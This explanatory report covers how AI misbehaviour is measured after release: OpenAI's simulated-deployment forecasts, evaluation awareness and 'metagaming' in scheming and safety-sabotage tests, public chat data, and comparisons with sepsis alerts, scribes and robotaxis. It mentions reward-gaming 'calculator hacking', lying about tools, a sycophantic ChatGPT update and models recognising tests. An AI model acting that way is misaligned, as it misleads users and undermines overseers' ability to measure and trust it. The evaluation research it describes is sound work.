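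The conversations may also have changed unusually little, because the study covers successive versions of one product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if a model's abilities jumped suddenly. The rates for a single model also varied from week to week, often by more than the difference between successive models. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation. The researchers measured GPT-5.4 over only two weeks, so part of the apparent forecasting error may be due to the timing of those measurements.

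Coding agents are harder to simulate than chat. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, such as reading files or contacting a server, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. The researchers had a second model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. When a detector model tried to pick the real session from each pair, it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% with them, about as often as guessing would. The detector and the tool simulator both used GPT-5.4, so a different detector might detect flaws that this one missed. The paper gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting, but no observed rates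 to check them against.

### Rare and unfamiliar failures

The simulation can find only failures that occur in the conversations it replays. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Tests with deliberately difficult prompts are still necessary to find rare but catastrophic failures, even though these tests don't measure how often such failures occur in use.

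It is less clear how well the automated audit finds new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers report that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but they already knew about the problem, and it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. The team takes this as evidence that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 3 replies per 100,000. This inference holds only if the audit detects every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one success is weak evidence that it does.

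### Can models tell a test from real use?

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by comparing GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with several conventional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript came from a test. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated for alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people intend), or for any reasoning about oversight, which the paper calls *metagaming*.

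| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

On all three measures, the simulated conversations are much closer to real use than any of the tests are. But a model can identify a test when asked without thinking about it while working. The detector identified every SWE-bench transcript as a test, often from obvious signs like a request for a file called "solution.py". Yet the model never mentioned an alignment test in its own reasoning.

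The 26.8% average for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one test, on sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 43.7%. Eight of the fifteen scheming tests had a rate of zero. A developer with a different set of tests could report a very different average.

These results show that conventional tests are easy to recognise, but they don't measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises one. The monitors more often judged that such reasoning influenced the model's decisions in alignment tests, but measuring the effect would require observing the model's behaviour with and without the suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers left the challenging prompts out of the comparison, so it can't explain why those prompts made weaker forecasts. OpenAI says that many of its usual tests come from real traffic and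 don't have this problem.

Evaluation awareness was slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A reply under the forum post of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises make a model wonder whether it is being tested, and that simulations without simulated tools contain fewer of these surprises. If so, the simulation may seem realistic on this measure partly because it leaves them out.

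### Can outsiders run the same check?

Only the developer has recent private conversations. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered by offering people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. The public data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

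In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual rates. They call the predictions "surprisingly accurate", which seems fair for conversations from 2023 and 2024. Still, 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, too wide a range for most decisions. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains few long tasks with tools, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

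Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning. For misaligned behaviour, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0 in the five-model comparison. Accuracy fell much more for concealed uncertainty, because a grader needs to know where the model was uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, and the two rankings almost matched (rank correlation 0.97). This may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may largely reflect everyday faults, such as false statements and poorly judged refusals, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence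 about high-stakes risks. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. The order hardly changed when they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### How far can the evidence be trusted?

OpenAI studied its own models, used its own model as the grader and chose which conversations to include. The ChatGPT data came only from people who let the company use their conversations to improve its models. OpenAI excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that other companies build on its models. People may well use temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, and businesses set up the models differently, so the measured rates may not apply to temporary chats or business use.

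Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison consistent, but it can also hide the graders' mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags harmless replies in both the simulation and real use, the forecast can look perfect even though both rates are too high. The GPT-5.5 system card shows how such a mistake can arise. The safety score on challenging hate prompts fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 to 0.868 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

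There appears to be no independent replication yet, and a full one would need access to private conversations. Outsiders can make forecasts from WildChat but can't check them without the developer's help. The simplest improvement would be for OpenAI to publish its forecasts for each new model on release day, and for an outside auditor to grade a sample of real conversations afterwards. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and the GPT-5.5 card also includes rates estimated from production-like traffic.

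### Is testing the model enough?

A more basic objection is that a model's safety in use isn't a property of the model alone. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express deployed behaviour B as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the *scaffolding* around it (its instructions, memory, tools and interface) and C is the context, including the users, the task and any human oversight. They imagine the same model in two clinical systems. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other first makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. No test of the model alone can distinguish the two systems.

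The logic is sound, but it shows only that scaffolding can matter, not how much it usually does. OpenAI's results are arguably better evidence on that point than the clinical example, because differences in the simulated environment produced the largest forecasting errors even when the researchers kept the model and the conversations the same. Deployment simulation also partly addresses the objection, because it tests the model in conditions close to real use. But it grades one reply at a time, so it can't show whether users noticed or corrected a mistake.

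Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined what existing benchmarks measure. Two trained coders scored 11 of them from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured) on eight properties, such as how a system handles unclear requests and whether it remembers what a user said earlier. All 11 scored 0 on whether a system helps users check its answers, as did five additional benchmarks. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, scored 1 on whether users can steer how the system works, and the other ten scored 0. The highest total was 8 out of 16, shared by τ-bench and Common Ground, a test of collaboration on puzzles.

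A zero means that the benchmark doesn't score the property, not that models lack it. The result also depends on judgement. One coder gave HELM a 1 for helping users check answers, but the final score was 0 because the rules favoured the stricter reading. Three of the eight properties come from the researchers' own earlier work, and the researchers accept that a different list would have produced a different audit. The finding about checking answers is still useful, because people who rely on a system for medical or legal questions need a way to catch its mistakes.

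In one experiment, researchers gave three models 15 prompts under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts, and scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it helped the user check it. When the instructions told models to state uncertainty and suggest checks, Claude Opus 4.7's average score on unclear requests rose from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33, and Llama 4 Scout's fell from 1.25 to 0.50, although that drop could be due to chance. The GPT-4o result is odd because the paper also includes a sample conversation in which the same instructions led GPT-4o to list its assumptions and ways to verify its advice. The experiment shows that the same instructions can affect models differently, but it is weak evidence about typical deployments because it had no real users and only 12 unclear requests per model and set of instructions.

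Apparently no one has published a reply to the paper, but it responds to some likely objections. Companies might say that they already learn about deployed systems from telemetry. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that clicks, speed and customer retention measure the company's goals, and don't show whether users could check what the system told them. That is true of those measures, though OpenAI's graders show that a company can learn more from its logs if it reads the conversations. Another objection is that nobody could compare developers if each deployment needed its own test. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose giving every model the same scaffolding, which makes comparison possible, but that scaffolding may not resemble the buyer's.

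They also want anyone who claims that a model is aligned to state which model, scaffolding and context the evidence covers. A claim based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts would cover single replies by GPT-5.4 Thinking during two weeks in March 2026, in ChatGPT conversations without attachments, with people who let OpenAI use their data.

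## What do medicine and driving show about headline figures and local results?

Outsiders struggle to check claims about chatbots because developers hold the conversation records. Medicine and driving are easier to study because the same product runs in very different hospitals or cities, researchers can count outcomes such as infections and injuries, and people other than the developer keep many of the records. Hospitals keep patient charts, police file crash reports, and US regulators collect reports of crashes involving automated driving.

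### A sepsis model at one hospital

In sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, so guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

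Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve of only 0.63. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that nearly one patient in five triggered an alert and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Out of every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 involved sepsis and nearly 200 led to an alert, but only about 24 involved both.

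Much of the gap came from how each side defined a case. Epic used billing records to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by picking up what clinicians already suspected. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and they excluded scores from patients whom clinicians had already begun to treat. Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients. That seems right, since an alert is of little use once staff have ordered antibiotics.

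*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined later results from other hospitals and found an average of 0.65, so Michigan's result was not an exception. The differences between sites were unlikely to be due to chance.

### Does the newer version do better?

Epic released a second version in 2022. Each hospital trains it on data from its own past patients, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that it learns to predict sepsis under the published clinical definition Sepsis-3. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

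In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, also using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. To compare the sites, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model would flag 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
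|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Alerts to check per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, so this time the developer's figure held up, and two of the four health systems exceeded it. The new version also beat the original at every site. But a hospital can't tell from the area under the curve where to set its threshold. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but at none of the others.

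Nor does a higher area under the curve guarantee that alerts are more often right, because that also depends on how common sepsis is:

share of flagged patients with sepsis = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here s is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, p is the share of all patients who have sepsis, and f is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model wrongly flags. At Oregon, p is 6.4% and f is 12%. At MetroHealth, which has the highest area under the curve, p is 1.8% and f is 4%. With s at 60%, the formula gives about 25% for Oregon and 22% for MetroHealth, close to the study's figures. MetroHealth's alerts are right less often because sepsis is rarer there, even though its model wrongly flags patients without sepsis at a third of Oregon's rate.

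The 60% also excludes anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour. Wong and colleagues left these patients out because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if no blood count is available. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on whether patients or alerts are counted. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so it can flag the same patient repeatedly. At Michigan, about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis at some point during their stay, but staff would have had to check 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though it would not make each one more accurate.

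Differences between patients may explain some of the variation. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis when they reached the emergency department, which is easier to predict than sepsis that starts during a long and complicated stay. The results may also slightly overstate the model's performance, because the researchers counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. The share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after hospitals installed the new version, which makes a large overstatement less likely. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

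### One AI agent, five kinds of evidence

A hospital can check a sepsis score against what happened to the patient, but there is no single correct answer for a tool that writes medical notes. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines several kinds of evidence on Hyperscribe, an agent used in medical practices that listens to a consultation and updates the patient's electronic record. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe.

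Twenty clinicians wrote scoring rubrics for 823 cases, about nine in ten of which came from real consultations. The company then ran seven versions of the agent on every case and used software to score the notes. It also tracked speed, errors and costs, and collected 107 comments from clinicians using the product between September and December 2025.

| Version | Median rubric score | Lower quartile |
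|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| Revised data format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Separate detection for each section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The rubric scores and the clinicians' comments both improved over the project, but seem to have done so for different reasons. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, and positive remarks rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues credit this largely to changes in prompts, data formats and the way the agent detects instructions. Complaints about thin treatment plans, for example, almost disappeared after a November release that included such changes. But the median rubric score rose only when the company switched to newer language models,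 not in the versions that tested changes of this kind.

One explanation is that the rubrics were weak where users had complained. The clinicians who wrote them said treatment plans were especially hard to turn into scoring criteria. The median may also be the wrong figure to watch, because complaints tend to come from the worst notes. The fourth version improved the lower quartile by 8.5 points over the third, while the median fell slightly. Newer language models may also partly explain the more positive comments, if they reached users in the same months.

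The comments are weak evidence in any case. The September percentages could come from as few as 14 comments, and the December ones from as few as 20. The practices were early adopters, and a clinician who gave up on the product would have stopped commenting. Shah and colleagues argue that the continued comments suggest users had not lost interest, but they don't report how many consultations the comments came from.

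Some faults could show up only in use. About a fifth of the comments concerned the controls, such as a recording that a clinician could not stop without first resuming it. A rubric that scores the finished note can't detect this problem, which the company fixed by redesigning the buttons. In another case, the agent recorded the psychiatric history of a patient's father as the patient's own. The company rewrote the prompt to distinguish between speakers and changed its speech-to-text supplier, and then received only two more such complaints. Technical monitoring would not have caught this error, because a note with the wrong person's history still counts as a success. By that measure, 99.6% of attempts to produce a note in the experiments eventually succeeded.

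The evidence on cost and quality was easier to reconcile. Using smaller models for simple steps cut costs by 20% to 30% without lowering the rubric scores, so the company had a good reason to make the change. Creating the rubrics took 919 hours of clinicians' time, but testing another version costs only about $3,600.

The paper's list of outcomes for user reports gives "Cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)" as an example of a problem that needs longer investigation. One such event could matter more than several points on the median, and it would not show up in any of the paper's averages.

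### Time saved and mistakes made

Shah and colleagues report that most research on AI note-taking tools has measured time. Afshar and colleagues followed 20 clinicians through 8,527 consultations and recorded documentation time and burnout. A randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* compared two products among 238 physicians and also focused on efficiency. The trial reported occasional inaccuracies but had no systematic way to study them.

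Comparing measured time with clinicians' reports of burnout is useful because a tool might save minutes without making the work feel easier. But agreement between the two is little evidence that the notes are accurate. A doctor who stops checking drafts carefully would save time and might well feel less burdened, while mistakes built up in patients' records. Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination rate of only 1.47%, but nearly half of the hallucinations were clinically major. Shah and colleagues have a commercial interest in pointing out this gap, since their rubrics are meant to fill it, but a clinic that sees only time savings and satisfaction scores still has no evidence that its records are accurate.

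### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes a dashboard that compares its crashes with those of human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag inflated, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The last figure is based on about 3 crashes, when 58 were expected.

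The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, provides an outside check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Both analyses find fewer crashes overall, but their results for some cities differ sharply.

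| | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: human baseline | Waymo: difference | IIHS: difference in police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| All cities studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

San Francisco has the largest reduction of these four cities in Waymo's figures but only a modest one in IIHS's. Austin's result in the IIHS study is based on few miles, because Waymo had only just started there. The studies also cover different years and count different crashes, so the contrast doesn't mean either is wrong.

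Waymo's own injury rate varies little from city to city, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human baseline ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Most of the variation in Waymo's percentages therefore comes from the baseline. Waymo calculates the baseline from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on the kinds of street its cars use, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This weighting is sensible because a taxi working downtown all day faces more danger than the average car in the county, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen.

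The baseline is also an average across drivers, including people who are drunk or tired. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional driver would want a different comparison.

Waymo also adjusts the injury-crash rate for human drivers upward, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. If it divides the reported rate by 0.68, the rate before the adjustment was about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage without the adjustment would be about 74% instead of 82%. Leaving out the adjustment would be unfair to Waymo, which must report every alleged injury, but a single national estimate may not fit each city. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so its results probably understate its advantage in those categories.

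Waymo counts only miles without a human driver. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police data also exclude such vehicles. It includes crashes regardless of fault, so a crash in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind counts in full. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the reduction from the human benchmark is only 48% for these, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) introduced this breakdown by crash type.

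Comparisons of Waymo with human drivers depend on how serious a crash must be to count. Companies' reports to NHTSA include very minor contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Until a rule change in 2025, companies even had to report a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Comparing Waymo's total with police records would make it look much worse than it is. Waymo therefore compares outcomes that both sources record fairly well, such as injuries and airbag deployments. Its advantage tends to be larger for more serious crashes. In an earlier study of 7.14 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo had 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but only about half as many police-reported crashes.

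IIHS instead cleaned up the companies' reports by removing hundreds of duplicates, along with cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. Researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each of the remaining 736 crashes, which involved several companies. They found that 22% met that standard, including 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos. IIHS therefore removes minor crashes from Waymo's total, whereas Waymo adds estimated crashes to the human total. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, and this agreement is the best reason to believe the overall figure.

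The check isn't fully independent. IIHS used crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied, and Waymo quotes the institute's chief research officer on its dashboard under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". NHTSA can investigate a company that fails to report crashes, which gives Waymo a strong reason to report them, but nobody has the same power over its voluntary mileage figures. IIHS accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Its main complaint is that the federal reporting system is too poor to monitor a large expansion.

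### What volunteers can show about Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and change lanes, but a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. The disengagement data on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard at launch came from volunteers who log their own journeys. Electrek (2025) called this dataset less than ideal but better than nothing, since Tesla had released so little data. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had shared the data the month before. Elias Martinez, who hosts the volunteers' site, does not promote Tesla, and in July 2025 he argued that its robotaxis were nowhere near safe enough to run without human monitors (Hetzner, 2025, *‘Elon is gambling’*).

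The FSD Community Tracker defines a disengagement as a case in which the driver has to steer, brake or accelerate to correct the car. A disengagement is critical if safety was at stake, for example if the car was about to run a red light, and non-critical if the car merely chose the wrong lane. The tracker's main figure is miles per critical disengagement.

In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a 2026 post on a personal blog, Roth found data from only 387 testers, who tend to be experienced and enthusiastic North American users. He investigated why the main figure had jumped to 9,300 city miles with version 14.1 of the software and then collapsed. He concluded that early users had driven too few miles for a reliable estimate, and that the true figure is around 1,500 to 2,000.

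For example, suppose volunteers have driven 9,000 miles with a new version and recorded one critical disengagement. The dashboard would show 9,000 miles per disengagement, and one more event would cut that to about 4,500. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1,600 miles to more than 350,000, so a later figure of 1,800 would not be evidence that the software had become worse.

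Roth is less convincing when he rules out other explanations. To test whether new users had lowered the average, he excluded people with fewer than 50 miles and found almost no change, but a new user could pass 50 miles within days. His comparison of the same drivers on versions 13 and 14 includes only 17 people.

A disengagement records a driver's judgement that something was going wrong, so even far more data on disengagements would not directly measure crashes. That judgement varies, because a nervous driver takes over early and a complacent one may not notice the danger. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. Roth divides Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles per major crash by about 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, which gives roughly 2,700 disengagements per crash. This doesn't mean that only one disengagement in 2,700 would have ended in a crash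 without the intervention, because the crashes in Tesla's figure happened with drivers ready to step in. The volunteers' data may still be useful for spotting recurring faults or following large changes over several versions.

Tesla has much better data and has published some results to support an application for European approval. On its *Article 39* dashboard, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, with Full Self-Driving than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features on. Using other Teslas as the baseline avoids comparing new cars with old ones. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, and Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult manoeuvres. If people prefer to drive themselves in heavy rain, the system will look safer than it is. The figures also measure the software and an attentive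 driver together, so readers cannot compare them with Waymo's driverless record.

### What made comparison possible

To compare a headline figure with local results, researchers need a shared denominator, a shared definition of the event, and access to the underlying records. With good access, they can often correct for mismatched definitions. The Michigan team applied a different definition of sepsis to patients' records, and IIHS reviewed crash reports and removed the trivial ones. For the second version of Epic's model, the developer and the hospitals already used the same definition, and their accuracy figures largely agreed.

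Event reports can't be used to calculate a rate without a denominator. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate their crash rates without their mileage. Hyperscribe's evaluation has a similar gap. Rubric scores are based on notes and user feedback is based on comments, so a smaller share of complaints among the comments can't be converted into a rate of faulty notes. Canvas Medical could fix this by publishing the number of consultations each month.

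The Tesla volunteers publish their miles and definitions, but each driver decides what counts as unsafe. Waymo (2025) offers files that let researchers reproduce its results and lists the federal report behind each crash it counts. A critic who disagrees with one of Waymo's exclusions can therefore add those crashes back and recalculate the rate. Outsiders can't do the same with Tesla's own figures unless the company releases the records behind them.

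## How far can frontline reports be trusted, and what happens to them on the way up?

Users, staff and volunteers notice faults that central tests miss, but how many reports they send depends on their habits as well as on the system:

reports per use = true failure rate × chance that someone notices and reports a failure

Differences in reporting can therefore produce a wrong ranking of sites. In an invented example, two sites each use the same AI system 10,000 times.

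| | Failures | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Site 2 | 15 | 60% | 9 |

Failures are about 2.7 times as common at site 1 as at site 2, but staff at site 2 are six times as likely to report one. A dashboard that counts reports would therefore make site 2 look more than twice as bad as site 1, even though site 2 is safer.

Staff at site 2 may have more time to check the system's output, or a manager who thanks them for speaking up. A shorter reporting form would help at site 1 if staff there see failures and don't report them, but not if they never see them.

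Incentives can make the counts even less reliable. Suppose head office starts rewarding sites for filing few reports, and staff at site 2 respond by reporting only 20% of failures. The site's count drops from 9 to 3, below site 1's, although the system fails as often as before.

### Estimating the failures nobody reported

Head office can estimate how many failures went unreported if it has two incomplete lists of failures from different sources. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are marked.

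In another invented example, users report 60 failures in a month, an audit of the system's logs finds 40, and 12 failures appear on both lists. Users therefore reported 12 of the audit's 40 failures, or 30%. If they also reported 30% of all failures, their 60 reports imply a total of 200:

estimated total = found by users × found by audit ÷ found by both = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The company knows of 88 failures (60 + 40 − 12), so an estimated 112 are on neither list. The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap. Even if the true total is 200, chance could easily produce an overlap of 8 or 16, and the estimate would then be 300 or 150.

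The method assumes that the two lists are independent, so that a failure on one is no more or less likely than any other failure to be on the other. This is often false because some failures are easier for everyone to spot. Suppose there are 400 failures, 100 obvious and 300 subtle. Users report 60% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 90. The audit finds 50% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 80. About 33 failures are on both lists, so the estimate is 90 × 80 ÷ 33, or about 218, just over half the true number. A wrong answer that sounds right may escape both users and auditors, and the estimate leaves out such failures entirely. The estimate is also too low if auditors choose sessions because users complained about them.

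The estimate is too high when the two sources overlap too little. This can happen if auditors skip sessions that users have already reported, or if users mostly notice bad advice while the audit mostly catches software errors. Poor matching also raises the estimate, from 200 to 300 if the company fails to match 4 of the 12 shared failures. When the matching is good and the auditors choose sessions at random, the most likely error is that both sources miss the subtle failures, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

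The same calculation can correct the comparison between the two sites. If an audit finds 20 failures at site 1, and staff had reported 2 of them, the estimate is 4 × 20 ÷ 2, or 40. If an audit finds 10 at site 2, and staff had reported 6, the estimate is 9 × 10 ÷ 6, or 15. Counts this small would be too unreliable in practice, but several months of data might be enough to show which site needs help.

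### Who should collect reports, and what should they contain?

Most complaints about AI systems never enter a calculation like this because nobody collects them in a consistent form. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes collecting them consistently and compares three candidates to do it.

The developer knows when it changed the system and can repair it, but it can also ignore the reports or keep the findings to itself. A customer such as a hospital can't rewrite the product, but it can warn its staff and press the supplier for a fix. An outside body, such as a regulator or a charity, sees little beyond the reports, but it can go to the press or to court. Charities in particular have trouble with funding. The proposal mentions UberCheats, a browser extension that won praise as an outside check but no longer exists.

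The contents of a report depend on the harm the organiser wants to find. Applicants reporting a bank's loan algorithm might give demographic details and say why they suspect discrimination. ChatGPT users might attach a transcript and a note. Doctors who use an AI *scribe* (a note-taking tool like Hyperscribe) might send a comment with the draft and their edits. The edits are especially useful because they show corrections the doctor made without complaining. A form can also ask about experiences over several weeks, which no single transcript would show.

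Pooling the reports makes it possible to act on a pattern. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. The customer may get an answer, but the researchers behind the proposal know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaints as a whole. The US vaccine reporting system, by contrast, is used to look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors first noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Analysis of the pooled reports later suggested that the extra risk was limited to younger men. The researchers argue that grouping the reports by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

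Users sometimes pool their reports by accident on social media. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The fault affected nearly everyone and produced funny or shocking screenshots, so examples spread quickly. An equally serious fault that affected only a few people and produced nothing worth sharing could go unnoticed.

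A formal system would still hear from some people more than others. Some won't know that it exists or will find the form too long, and a few may send false reports to damage a product. Reporting rates may also vary between groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group makes up 20% of users and sends 50% of the reports. Its members send four times as many reports per person as everyone else:

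(50 ÷ 20) ÷ (50 ÷ 80) = 4

Suppose one group reports failures at four times the rate of everyone else. Its members may encounter more failures, or they may be more likely to report them. If analysts can show that members are at most twice as likely to report a failure, they can conclude that failures are at least twice as common in the group. This conclusion depends on the limit being right, so analysts need other evidence to set it, such as a check on a sample of cases. A method for auditing loan decisions also includes a limit on how far reporting rates can differ.

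According to the proposal, no AI system in mainstream use appears to have a scheme that meets its full definition. The proposal acknowledges that only a real scheme can show whether people would send enough usable reports.

### What doctors reported about an AI scribe

The closest thing to a trial is *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers comments that doctors in a large US hospital system typed into Abridge, a commercial scribe, between June 2024 and October 2025. The scribe drafted notes for 50,123 consultations by 470 doctors. Doctors commented on only 467 of these consultations (0.93%). The comments came from 55 of the doctors, one of whom sent 151, nearly a third of the total.

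The 0.93% is not an error rate. Some comments asked for new features or complained about bullet points rather than reporting a mistake. Most mistakes may never lead to a comment, because a doctor who spots one can correct the note in seconds and move on.

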